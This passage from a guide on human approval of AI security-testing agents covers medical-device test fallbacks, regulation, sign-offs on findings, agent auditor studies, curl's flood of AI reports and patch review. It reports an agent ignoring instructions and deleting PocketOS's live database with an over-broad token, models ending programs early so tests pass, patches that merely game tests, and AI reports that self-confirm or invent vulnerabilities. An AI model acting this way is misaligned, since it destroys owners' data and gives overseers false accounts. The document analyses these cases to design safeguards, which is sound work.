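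Stopping the agent doesn't restart a frozen pump, so the ward needs a manual fallback that works without the network: charged spare pumps, printed prescriptions, enough nurses who can set a dose by hand, and telephones or radios that don't depend on the systems under test. The paging failure shows why separate telephones or radios are necessary. Before signing, the ward lead should rehearse the fallback by asking a nurse to find a spare pump and set it up from the printed prescription.

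Before a withdrawn pump goes back to a patient, clinical engineering restarts it, compares its software and settings with a copy made before the test, and removes any account or file the agent created. The engineer then checks the flow rate, alarms and battery, reconnects the pump to the management server, and signs for it by serial number. The FDA suggests that manufacturers include backup and restore procedures in a device's labelling, so the engineer should have those instructions ready. A pump that failed during the test stays out of use, even if a restart seems to have fixed it.

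To close the test, the security lead cancels the agent's permissions and the network team removes the special switch rules. The hospital reports any weakness in the pump to its manufacturer, because the hospital usually can't patch the pump itself. If the test disrupted a device, the hospital should also consider reporting the problem to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems. According to TechNation, a magazine for clinical engineers, the database accepts reports of malfunctions with a cyber cause, even if no patient was harmed. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries connected with a device, but reporting other malfunctions is generally voluntary. A few voluntary reports of device failures caused by scans would help other hospitals more than another anonymous anecdote.

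### What health-sector rules require

The FDA's nonbinding guidance for manufacturers, dated 3 February 2026, recommends that they submit penetration test reports when seeking permission to sell a device. Each report should cover the testers' independence and technical expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods, and the results. The manufacturer should also submit the original report from any outside testing firm and explain why it left any weakness unrepaired. After release, the manufacturer should test at regular intervals that match the risk, for example once a year.

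These recommendations do not mention autonomous agents. A footnote gives the name, version and settings as examples of testing tool details. For an agent, the equivalent would be the model and harness versions, the instructions and the limits in force, because another model could run a different test from the same instructions. The guidance also calls for information on how independent the testers are from the developers, but it does not address cases where the same AI model helped write the device's software and then tested it.

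The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient information, currently requires US hospitals to conduct a risk analysis and periodically evaluate their safeguards. It doesn't specifically require a penetration test, and it has no provision for autonomous testing agents. A testing firm that handles patient data for a hospital generally needs a contract that binds it to protect the data, and a company that hosts the agent's model may need one too.

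The rule also requires hospitals to keep certain documents, including their security policies and written records of required assessments, for six years from the date they were created or last in effect, whichever is later. A test report that forms part of a risk analysis should therefore be kept for that period. The rule is less clear about an agent's raw log, which may contain thousands of commands as well as patient data. The safe course is to keep the approvals, actions and results for the full six years and mask patient data not needed as evidence.

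A proposed revision of the HIPAA Security Rule would add annual penetration tests and twice-yearly vulnerability scans (Leung, *HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul*, 2026), as well as asset inventories, network maps and network segmentation (Bright Defense, *HIPAA Rule Rewrite Puts Cyber Controls On The Clock*, 2026). The revision is not in force. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government, which had projected a final rule for May 2026, now classes the revision as a "long-term action" and projects final action for July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that the new date is a planning estimate, while Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads it as a sign that the government still intends to complete the revision.

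If the annual requirement is kept, hospitals will have a strong incentive to use agents, which are cheaper than a team of people. More tests would also mean more chances to disrupt care. The inventories and segmentation in the same proposal would reduce that danger, so a hospital would be wise to complete them before running more tests.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop and validate device software with information security in mind, and to state the security measures a device needs from the network around it. EU guidance on device cybersecurity, MDCG 2019-16, lists penetration testing as one way to check this. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after they sell the last device of that type, or fifteen years for implants. A separate law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many hospitals to have procedures for assessing whether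 their security measures work. In the UK, large NHS organisations assess themselves against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which treats regular vulnerability testing, with third-party checks, as a sign of good practice.

These European and British rules set security goals and largely leave it to the manufacturer or the hospital to decide how to run a test. They don't specify who in a hospital must approve an autonomous agent's scan, or whether staff must take a pump off the ward first. A hospital that wants such rules has to write them into its own policies and its contract with the testing firm.

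## Approving findings before they are recorded or reported

Suppose the hospital's agent reports that its infusion pumps accept a factory password. If this finding is recorded as critical, clinical engineering may pull 120 pumps off the wards that afternoon. If the finding is false, the nurses lose the equipment for no reason, even though the agent never touched a pump in use.

A company's release system may be set to refuse new versions while a critical finding is open, so a mistaken critical finding blocks the release. A finding in a compliance file can stay there for years, and an auditor may ask why nobody acted on it. A finding about an open-source library goes to outside maintainers, often volunteers, who have to work out whether it is real.

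The harness can let the agent draft findings freely, but it should hold each draft for approval before it opens a repair ticket, blocks a release, enters the compliance file or leaves the organisation. If a draft is plausible and serious, the owner can still allow a precaution that is easy to reverse, such as pausing a release for two hours while someone checks the finding.

### Three separate sign-offs

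A finding needs three sign-offs: that it is true, that its severity is right, and that the owner may disclose it.

| Sign-off | Question | Who can answer it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Does this weakness exist on this system, as described? | Someone who can reproduce it | Staff repair something that works, or leave a real hole open |
| Severity | How much harm could it do here, and how soon? | The person responsible for the system | Trivial repairs delay urgent ones |
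| Disclosure | Who outside may learn of it, when, and in how much detail? | The owner, with legal or privacy advice | Attackers learn of it before a patch exists, or private data leaks |

In a small company one person may answer all three questions, but the approval request should still list them separately. With a single "approve" button, someone who has checked only that the customer portal's search page is faulty would also be approving the "critical" rating and an email to the software's maintainers.

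Before approving a finding as true, a person should reproduce the weakness in a fresh session, without the agent's leftover files or logins. *Agentic AI Pen Testing* (Kaplan, 2026) lists typical false findings that this would expose. An agent may match a known weakness to the wrong version of a product, treat an error page as proof of a break-in, or write an exploit that looks convincing but has no effect. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells testing by human researchers, so he has a commercial reason to stress agents' mistakes.

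The record should also name whoever confirmed the finding. In May 2026, an AI-written report on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who found the word amusing because the AI had confirmed the vulnerabilities itself.

### Agents as auditors of clinical AI models

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether agents can do a security audit and write the report without help. The agents audited AI models that predict a diagnosis or death from patient data. Each agent worked in an isolated container with a prediction model, a patient dataset and written instructions, but no ready-made code. It had 40 turns and could run one command per turn.

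The agent had to measure four things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Robustness (35% of the total):** how well the predictions hold up when an attacker makes small, harmful changes to the input.
- **Privacy (25%):** how hard it is to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.
- **Calibration (20%):** whether predicted risks match reality, so that about 70 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 70% have the outcome.
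- **Boundary distance (20%):** how many small steps a patient's data can move before the prediction flips.

The weighted total, multiplied by 100, determines the verdict. A score of 80 or more means "production", 65 to 80 means "conditional", and anything lower means "not recommended". A hospital that adopted the scheme could block a deployment based on that verdict alone.

Eniolade created six variants of the task by building three prediction models on each of two datasets, one of breast cancer diagnoses and one of deaths in intensive care. For each dataset, one model was undefended, one was calibrated and one was hardened against attack. Three AI models each acted as the auditing agent in three runs of each variant, for 54 runs in total.

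Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each earned full marks in all 18 runs, while GPT-4o did so in 11. In five of its failed runs, GPT-4o stopped without writing a report, in another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it got the total wrong. With so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%. GPT-4o's 18 runs also cost the most, at $27, compared with $12 for Claude and $8 for GPT-4.1.

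These success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and the GPT-4.1 version from April 2025, long before the GPT-6 models that took over Zero Energy. The task was also narrower than a real audit, because the instructions spelled out each attack step by step. The thresholds of 65 and 80 rest on one researcher's work. Eniolade is the study's only author and also devised the scoring framework, in a companion preprint that has not been independently peer reviewed.

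Claude's totals are also less reassuring than they look. They were identical across all three runs of each variant only because Claude chose the same random seed every time, which the reference solution also happened to use. A reviewer who reruns an audit to check it should change the seed.

### What a verdict can hide

In the run with the wrong total, GPT-4o measured all four components within the study's tolerance but reported a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. Both totals are below 65, which gives the verdict "not recommended", so a reviewer who reads only the verdict will miss the error.

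The error could still do harm later. If a hospital filed the 34.84 and a retest the next year gave 57, its prediction model would seem to have improved by 22 points when nothing had changed. In three of the six variants, an error of the same size would have changed the verdict. For example, the hardened cancer model's score would have dropped from 90.41 to 68.41, changing its verdict from "production" to "conditional".

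No person needs to spend time on this kind of mistake. With the reference values for the four components, the sum is

0.35 × 0.004 + 0.25 × 0.991 + 0.20 × 0.622 + 0.20 × 0.974 ≈ 0.568,

or 56.8 out of 100. The harness should calculate the total itself and hold any report that gives a different one.

A correct sum can still produce the wrong verdict if the measurements are imprecise. The study accepted any total within 5 points of the reference score.

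| Prediction model | Reference score | Accepted range | Verdicts within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, undefended | 56.84 | 51.84 to 61.84 | Not recommended |
| Cancer, calibrated | 71.21 | 66.21 to 76.21 | Conditional |
| Cancer, hardened | 90.41 | 85.41 to 95.41 | Production |
| Intensive care, undefended | 55.60 | 50.60 to 60.60 | Not recommended |
| Intensive care, calibrated | 59.60 | 54.60 to 64.60 | Not recommended |
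| Intensive care, hardened | 77.71 | 72.71 to 82.71 | Conditional or production |

The last row straddles the threshold of 80. If an agent measured that model's calibration and boundary distance each 0.10 too high, the largest error the study allowed for a component, the total would be about 81.7. The automatic scorer would give full marks because it doesn't check the verdict, and the report would clear for production a model that should get only conditional approval.

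No agent made this mistake, and every total submitted for that variant was between 77.46 and 77.71. But a tolerance reasonable for grading agents is too loose for deciding whether to deploy a model. If the margin of error around a score crosses a threshold, the finding should go to a person who can see both the score and the margin.

Reviewers need to question even a perfect component score. Both hardened models scored 1.0 for robustness. Eniolade acknowledges that this may be because the models resist attack or because the simplified attack never found a harmful direction. If a better attack lowered the cancer model's robustness score below about 0.70, that model's total score would fall below 80.

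The study's logs can't be used to settle such questions because they hold only one record per run, with the score, the submitted report, the number of turns and the amount of text processed, and no step-by-step trace of commands and results. Eniolade thinks GPT-4o probably did the sum by hand instead of in code, but says this is only an inference. An approver with the same logs could reject the 34.84 but couldn't tell whether the same fault had affected other reports.

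### Checking evidence outside the model

People can't check everything an agent drafts. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. The harness therefore has to remove or correct as many false claims as it can before a person sees them.

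*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, which also proposes the signed scope token, sets out three rules for approving findings, covering evidence, overstated claims and severity.

The evidence rule requires a receipt for every claim. A receipt is raw tool output, such as a web server's response, stored with the target, the time, the action that produced it and a fingerprint of its content. The harness then checks the claim in five steps, without using a model.

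1. It matches each receipt to a logged action on a target in scope, and drops any receipt it can't match.
2. It selects the check for that type of weakness. If it has no such check, it marks the claim for review by a person.
3. It makes sure that all the necessary receipts are there. A claim that one customer can read another's data, for instance, needs one receipt showing whose data it is and another showing the wrong customer reading it.
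4. It rejects the claim if any receipt contradicts it.
5. It marks the claim as confirmed only if the receipts pass the check, and otherwise leaves it for review.

Under this rule, a second model's agreement doesn't count as evidence. Dos Santos's NeuroSploit lets several models vote on findings, but only on those that pass fixed checks. It has 27 of these, and the one for SQL injection requires the harness to reproduce a difference between a normal request and an attack. The finding on the energy company's portal might pass this check, since the portal's odd search results were repeatable.

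Those searches would be evidence of SQL injection, but they wouldn't show that a customer can read other people's invoices. An agent might well claim both. Under the rule on overstated claims, the harness splits such a finding, keeps the part that the receipts support and removes the rest. If the supported part is true but harmless, it becomes an observation. If no part is supported, the harness records insufficient evidence or an invalid claim. Splitting the finding lets the approver accept a real weakness without also approving an exaggerated claim.

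The severity rule starts from CVSS, the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10. The harness calculates a score from the evidence, then caps it according to the harm the agent demonstrated.

| What the agent demonstrated | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|
| It reached the weakness but got no data | 6.9 |
| It read data | 8.9 |
| It changed data | 9.4 |
| It ran its own code, or crossed into another system | 10.0 |

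The harness records the potential severity as a separate number. Otherwise, an owner who sensibly refused a dangerous exploit would get a lower score for the weakness and might postpone the repair.

The paper's example shows why a person should still review the score. An agent provokes a database error on a login page but extracts nothing. If the harness scores only what happened, CVSS gives 0, because nobody lost any data or service. If it scores a full extraction that could also alter data, CVSS gives 9.1, which the cap lowers to 6.9. The paper's formula and example don't make clear which is the demonstrated score, so an owner could see the same weakness rated as harmless or as nearly high, depending on how the developer read the rule.

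A CVSS base score describes a weakness without accounting for how the organization uses the affected system. A flaw in a login page gets the same score whether the page protects a canteen menu or a hospital's drug orders, so the person responsible for the system has to decide how urgent the repair is.

### What NeuroSploit found and what it missed

The three rules have not been tested much on live targets. In the 3.55-hour run on the practice website, NeuroSploit scheduled 245 specialised agents, and 25 of them produced the 27 findings. It rated one finding critical, six high, fourteen medium, four low and two informational. Each finding came with receipt text, a reference to a proof-of-concept script and a record of the models' votes.

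The CVSS score field was empty in all 27 findings. The severity labels may be right, but this run doesn't show that the harness calculated them from evidence or capped them. Dos Santos also had no list of the site's actual weaknesses to compare with the findings, so the run can't show how many of the 27 were true or how many weaknesses the agents missed.

On a sister site with known SQL injection weaknesses, NeuroSploit again scheduled 245 agents and reported no confirmed findings. The runs ended while the agents were still observing the site, before any had produced the reproducible difference that the check requires. Dos Santos reports this as a missed weakness and says that a strict evidence rule excludes some true findings to avoid false ones.

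An owner could easily read that empty report as a clean result. A report with no findings therefore needs a truth sign-off too, and the approver should see which tests finished, which stopped early and which claims the harness withheld. An accurate record for the sister site would show that no agent completed the SQL injection test.

### When the target returns misleading evidence

A receipt proves that the target sent a certain response, but the response may be false. Some defenders plant decoys and fake replies to mislead attackers, and a security-testing agent can encounter them too.

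*ATOBench* measured how agents cope with altered responses. It placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and a practice web shop. The shop carried out every request as usual, and its weaknesses stayed the same throughout. Five models made 450 runs, in pairs that differed only in whether the proxy altered certain responses before the agent saw them. A run counted as a success if the agent obtained real evidence, reported the weakness and had a record that supported the report.

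| Weakness | What the proxy did | Success with honest responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Made successful attacks look like failures | 44.0% | 0% |
| One customer can read another's basket | Made the first two such baskets look like the agent's own, and empty | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Login token contains a password hash | Removed the hash from the first token | 84.0% | 58.7% |

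The SQL injection result is the most striking, but it was also the hardest case because the proxy altered every response to the attack patterns it recognised. In the other two cases, it stopped after altering one or two responses. The agent could still have got past the proxy by encoding the characters of the same attack differently. It tried another approach in 19 of the 75 altered runs, but did not recover the proof in any of them.

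In the altered SQL injection runs, agents typically took 14 more actions than in the matching unaltered runs, many of them repeats. A log full of attempts can therefore look like a thorough test when the agent has learned nothing. Doubling the time limit didn't help. In a separate set of 18 pairs with the longer limit, no agent confirmed the weakness when the proxy interfered.

The agents had only 40 tool calls in the SQL injection runs, and newer models may do better. *ATOBench* tested only responses that hid a weakness or its evidence. A target could also fake a successful attack, and the receipt for that attack would still be genuine.

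The system's owner can check the agent's results against the server's log, which the agent can't do. In *ATOBench*, the shop had accepted the malicious login, so its server records would have shown a success while the agent saw a failure. For a sample of important tests, the approver can ask the system's administrator to compare the agent's receipts with the server's log. If they differ, something between the agent and the server is altering the traffic, and the approver shouldn't sign a finding or a clean result until the team knows what it is.

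### Reporting a weakness to outside maintainers

Sometimes the weakness is in software that the owner uses but didn't write. The owner then needs the maintainers to fix it, and a false report wastes the time of people who never agreed to the test.

curl shows what this can cost. In January 2026 the project received seven reports within 16 hours and 20 in the first weeks of the year. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. In a talk that October, Stenberg took apart one AI-written report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. He had tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI. LWN recounts that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. The project ended its rewards for reports that January.

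By April, curl was getting about one report a day, up from one every 50 hours in 2025, and it confirmed 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities (Elektroniktidningen, *Nödrop*). Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The new reports are mostly accurate, but they are long and numerous, and he estimates that each takes hours to days to assess.

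In November, curl received a batch of findings from a scanner Anthropic runs for open-source projects that sign up. An automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

A reviewer who asked only whether each defect was real would have passed 41 of the 45. Only five were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, and the maintainers lowered the only medium rating to low. Part of the gap arose because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, the truth sign-off has to cover the exact claim, because showing that an attacker can use a bug takes different evidence from showing that the bug exists.

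Stenberg doesn't say whether anyone at Anthropic had checked the 45 findings before the email went out. Anthropic's general policy, *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, is to send human-reviewed reports, with suggested fixes where possible, at a pace maintainers can manage. This review takes time. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*), and Anthropic had disclosed only a small share of them.

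| Date | Vulnerabilities disclosed | Projects | Known to be patched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | Openwall (2026), quoting Anthropic's dashboard |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | Anthropic (2026) |

Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can disclose vulnerabilities. Yet the number of disclosed vulnerabilities with no known patch roughly tripled in those five months, from 1,499 to 4,458. The true number is lower because some projects fix a vulnerability without announcing it. SecurityWeek quotes the company as admitting that even its relatively slow pace adds to an overloaded system. Maintainers still have to fix the real vulnerabilities after review has removed the false reports.

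The Apache Software Foundation leaves more of the checking to the projects that maintain the code. In August 2026, its security and tooling teams scanned 230 of its repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in three days, and they now pass the results to each project through the foundation's usual disclosure process (Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*).

The disclosure sign-off also covers whether to keep the report private. Reporters normally keep a weakness private until a patch exists. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, argues in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that this is pointless for weaknesses that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same one the next day. curl now handles minor reports in public. Other projects may not agree, especially about serious weaknesses, so the approver needs to read the project's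 policy first.

Before a report leaves the organisation, the approver should check that:

1. a person has reproduced the weakness in the project's current version;
2. the report opens with a short explanation in that person's own words, as Stenberg asks;
3. it explains how an attacker could use the bug, by the project's own definition of a vulnerability;
4. it contains no customer data, passwords or details of the owner's network;
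5. the maintainers can cope with the number of reports in the batch.

If the report suggests a patch, someone has to test that too. The completely wrong finding in curl's batch recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

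## Approving fixes before they are applied

Even a wrong patch, like the one in curl's batch, does no harm until someone adopts it. An agent can therefore draft fixes freely, as long as people control whether each fix is merged into the code and whether it is deployed to a running system.

### Proposing, merging and applying

Suppose the energy company has confirmed the SQL injection in its portal's invoice search. The agent writes a patch that sends the customer's search text to the database separately from the command, so the database can't run the text as part of the command.

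| Step | What changes | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent writes a patch and tests it on a copy. The portal stays the same. | A standing approval for work on the copy |
| Merge | The patch joins the code from which the company builds its next release. | A developer who knows the code and didn't write the patch |
| Apply | The live portal starts to run the patched code. | The manager responsible for the portal, who also agrees the time and the way back |

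The developer decides whether the patch is correct, and the manager decides whether to apply it tonight, because even a correct patch can delay thousands of bills if it restarts the portal during the billing run.

At some companies, release software puts merged code on the live system within minutes, so a developer who approves a merge also approves the release, perhaps without realising it. An agent logged in to a server can also make fixes that never pass through the shared code, such as changing a file's permissions or deleting a disk. Whoever approves one of these has to check both the change and its timing.

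The approver needs the same details for a fix as for an exploit, including the exact commands and how to reverse them. The TechRadar opinion piece *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, also recommends listing every affected system and providing evidence that an attacker could exploit the weakness in the owner's environment.

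### The order of the checks

For the portal, the checks would run as follows.

1. Reproduce the attack on an unpatched copy. If it doesn't work there, its failure after the patch proves nothing.
2. Apply the patch to the copy and build it exactly as for a release.
3. Repeat the attack, along with variants that the agent hasn't seen. All of them should fail.
4. Replay a thousand ordinary searches and compare the invoices with those from the unpatched copy.
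5. Ask for approval. The harness fingerprints the patch so that the approved version is the one that goes live.
6. Release the patch to one of the portal's 20 servers.
7. Watch that server's errors, response times and empty search results.
8. Extend the release to the other servers, or roll it back if a measurement passes its limit.

The company should measure the watching period in searches instead of hours. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it takes about 3,000 clean searches to rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that affects one search in 1,000. On a quiet night the server might take until morning to reach that number.

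Rolling back a patch also restores the weakness it fixed, so the team should first block the attack some other way. Some patches are hard to roll back. If the new version converts stored invoices to a different format, the old version may be unable to read them. The approver should treat such a patch as irreversible.

### Why the agent can't be the only judge of its fix

An agent that misunderstands a weakness will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. Suppose its attack on the portal used an apostrophe, and it concludes that apostrophes are the problem. It blocks them, repeats the attack and sees it fail. But an attack without an apostrophe may still work, and a customer called O'Brien can no longer search by name. A developer who writes tests without first reading the agent's diagnosis is more likely to notice either fault.

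Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a training run in which a model had to make all the tests pass and learned to end the program before they ran. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes subtler cases, such as a patch that disables the feature under attack, or an agent that finds the official fix in the project's history. It warns that developers increasingly train models on runs that passed, so models learn from false passes to write more such patches.

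The harness should keep the tests where the agent can't edit them. Someone other than the agent should choose at least some of the attack variants and ordinary tasks.

### A patch that passed and was wrong

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Before mruby runs a program, its compiler translates it into simpler instructions. If a command has 14 or fewer arguments (the values it works on), the compiler passes them one by one. If there are more, it packs them into a list.

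Because of a wrong number in one condition, the compiler sometimes passed 15 arguments without packing them. Given a count of 15, mruby's virtual machine treated the first argument as a list and read memory it should not have. The program crashed in the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler.

mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which confirmed that the first argument was a list before unpacking it. The original attack no longer crashed the program, so the patch passed.

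The patch left two problems. A similar command still caused the same memory fault because it read its arguments through a routine the agent hadn't changed. Worse, when the first argument is a genuine list, mruby treats the contents of that list as all the arguments, so the patch replaced a visible crash with a wrong answer and no warning.

A reviewer can catch this pattern by asking why the bad value existed. If the patch only rejects the value where it does damage, the reviewer should ask where the program created it.

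### How often AI-written patches are right

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, the largest competition up to then for autonomous systems that find and patch software weaknesses. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real software with planted weaknesses. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 weaknesses and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task.

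Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, later checked how reliable automatic tests are. They gave two simpler agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same planted weaknesses, along with the attack and crash report for each. Two reviewers then read the patches that built, stopped the attack and passed the project's functional tests. They rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other agent (46%).

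Some of the rejected patches limited how many times a faulty loop could run but did not repair it. One patch produced wrong colours at the edges of images. Another was meant to stop an archive from writing files outside its folder, but it also rewrote harmless links.

The review took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch. The reviewers were researchers studying known weaknesses, so a busy developer with an unfamiliar bug would probably catch fewer mistakes in the same time.

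The competitors' accuracy varied widely. About 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two other teams. One team reached 100%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering, which included testing each patched program with random inputs for five minutes, and partly to the particular weaknesses the team patched.

In *PatchBench* (September 2026), Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 weaknesses from 32 real projects and judged the results by three increasingly strict standards.

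| Standard | Pass rate of the three best agents |
|---|---|
| The original attack no longer works | Over 97% |
| Several related attacks no longer work either | 75 to 82% |
| The program also gives the right results on harmless inputs and passes its own tests | About half |

There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. The benchmark is deliberately hard, because it includes only weaknesses whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. An owner with simpler weaknesses should see better results. But the drop from 97% to about half occurred on the same tasks, so it shows how much repeating a single attack can overstate success.

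Tests on public code may also overstate how well agents can fix a company's private code, which has no published fixes for them to reproduce. On an older benchmark of public weaknesses, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled fixes that human developers had already published.

The developers of commercial agents report less about accuracy. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google DeepMind said its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That total is hard to interpret without the number of patches reviewers rejected. SecurityBrief UK reports that CodeMender uses a judging tool to check that revised code behaves as before, but that human researchers still review every patch before it goes to a project.

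OpenAI says that its agent Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical findings. The agent proposes fixes for people to review, but OpenAI does not say what share of them are correct. In a related programme, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked on 19 open-source projects and got dozens of patches merged. The engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before it reached a maintainer, and the maintainers decided which patches to use.

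Human-written fixes also fail, so the same checks are worth running on a developer's patch. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete repairs in three widely used Python packages that later led to new vulnerabilities. Still, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written patches relied on minimal input checks and failed against simple variations of the attack, whereas human patches made more structural corrections.

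### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent trying to repair a fault deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder and its hosting provider agree on the main events (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*; Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

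The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging system, a separate copy for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to delete a storage volume. It searched the available files and found an access token for the hosting provider, Railway. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his account. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database.

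When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. His account describes the data loss as permanent, but he wrote it before Railway recovered the data. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that he later confirmed the recovery.

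Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make that choice obvious.

A token restricted to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided. Keeping every credential for the live system away from an agent that worked only on staging would also have prevented it. PocketOS had relied on written instructions against destructive commands, and the agent ignored them.

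The deletion also had no approval gate, but adding one might not have prevented it. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging. That explanation may not reflect what caused its choice, but if the agent did assume this, it might have asked Crane to approve "delete staging volume", and he might have agreed. The request would have helped only if the harness had looked up the volume and shown Crane that it held the live database.

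Finally, a delay would have limited the damage. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after users deleted them through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company extended the 48-hour period to software requests after the incident.

### An audit agent with power to repair

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company that deliberately gave an agent similar power. The company ran nine AI agents on separate machines. Another agent, called Tony, could log in to all nine machines to look for exposed passwords, loose file permissions and inconsistent settings, and repair what it found.

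| Severity | What Tony found on 11 March 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | Twelve credentials in one machine's startup file | Removed that day, with a backup |
| High | An AWS key in another machine's startup file | Removed that day, with a backup |
| High | Two files of credentials that other users of the machine could read | Permissions corrected that day |
| Medium | Four findings about credentials in working folders | Still open |

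After the repairs, an automatic check confirmed that the four high-severity problems were gone. Maiti doesn't describe any human approval before the repairs or explain whether the medium-severity findings were waiting for a person.

These fixes were much safer than deleting a volume, because each was small and a person could reverse it. But removing a key from a file doesn't cancel the key. Anyone who had already copied it could keep using it, and the backup of the startup file may contain it too. The company would have to replace the keys, which can stop every program that still depends on the old ones. Someone who knows those programs should approve that step. Maiti doesn't report whether the company replaced the keys.

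Maiti measures the number of problems and their status, but not whether the repairs interrupted work or made attacks less successful. Six of the nine machines had no problems above low severity. Maiti describes the deployment as lasting 90 days, but its dated stages span only 36, from 3 February to 11 March. The strongest protections, including a component that keeps raw keys away from the agents, were part of a system the company was still moving to.

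Maiti acknowledges that an attacker who took over Tony would gain access to the whole fleet, and suggests splitting scanning and repair between separately authorised systems. The scanner would need only read permission. The repair system could accept a short list of changes, such as tightening a file's permissions, and send everything else to a person.

### When attackers arrive before the reviewer

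Speed is the best argument for automatic fixes. TechRadar's contributor argues that repairing a weakness in minutes rather than a week leaves attackers almost no time to use it. He co-founded Mondoo, which has a commercial interest in automatic repair, but the argument is sound. Shen and colleagues cite a Google team's finding that software suppliers took an average of 52 days to fix vulnerabilities in 2021. If attackers can exploit a weakness within hours of its publication, a fix that waits for review until the next morning may come too late.

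The owner can often stop the attack before anyone has a patch. While a developer reviews the permanent repair, the company in the portal example could switch off invoice search or have its web firewall reject the kind of request the attack uses.

The following figures are invented. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of breaking in during each hour of exposure, a break-in costs $500,000 and the review takes 12 hours. An AI-written patch has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong patch costs $40,000 on average. Switching off invoice search costs $300 an hour.

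| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the portal exposed during the review | (1 − 0.98¹²) × $500,000 ≈ $108,000 |
| Apply the AI-written patch at once | 0.4 × $40,000 = $16,000 |
| Switch off invoice search during the review | 12 × $300 = $3,600 |

An unreviewed patch can be far better than an exposed system, as supporters of automatic repair argue. With these figures, containment is cheaper still, but only while switching off the feature costs less than about $1,330 an hour. If the feature is worth more than that and the firewall can't block the attack alone, the owner might reasonably apply the patch first and review it in the morning, provided the patch is easy to roll back and a wrong result wouldn't endanger anyone.

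People must approve containment measures before an emergency. For each measure, the owner should record what triggers it, which systems it may affect, how to undo it and whom the harness must alert. The team should also practise undoing it. An agent allowed to block one web page shouldn't be able to disconnect the whole portal.

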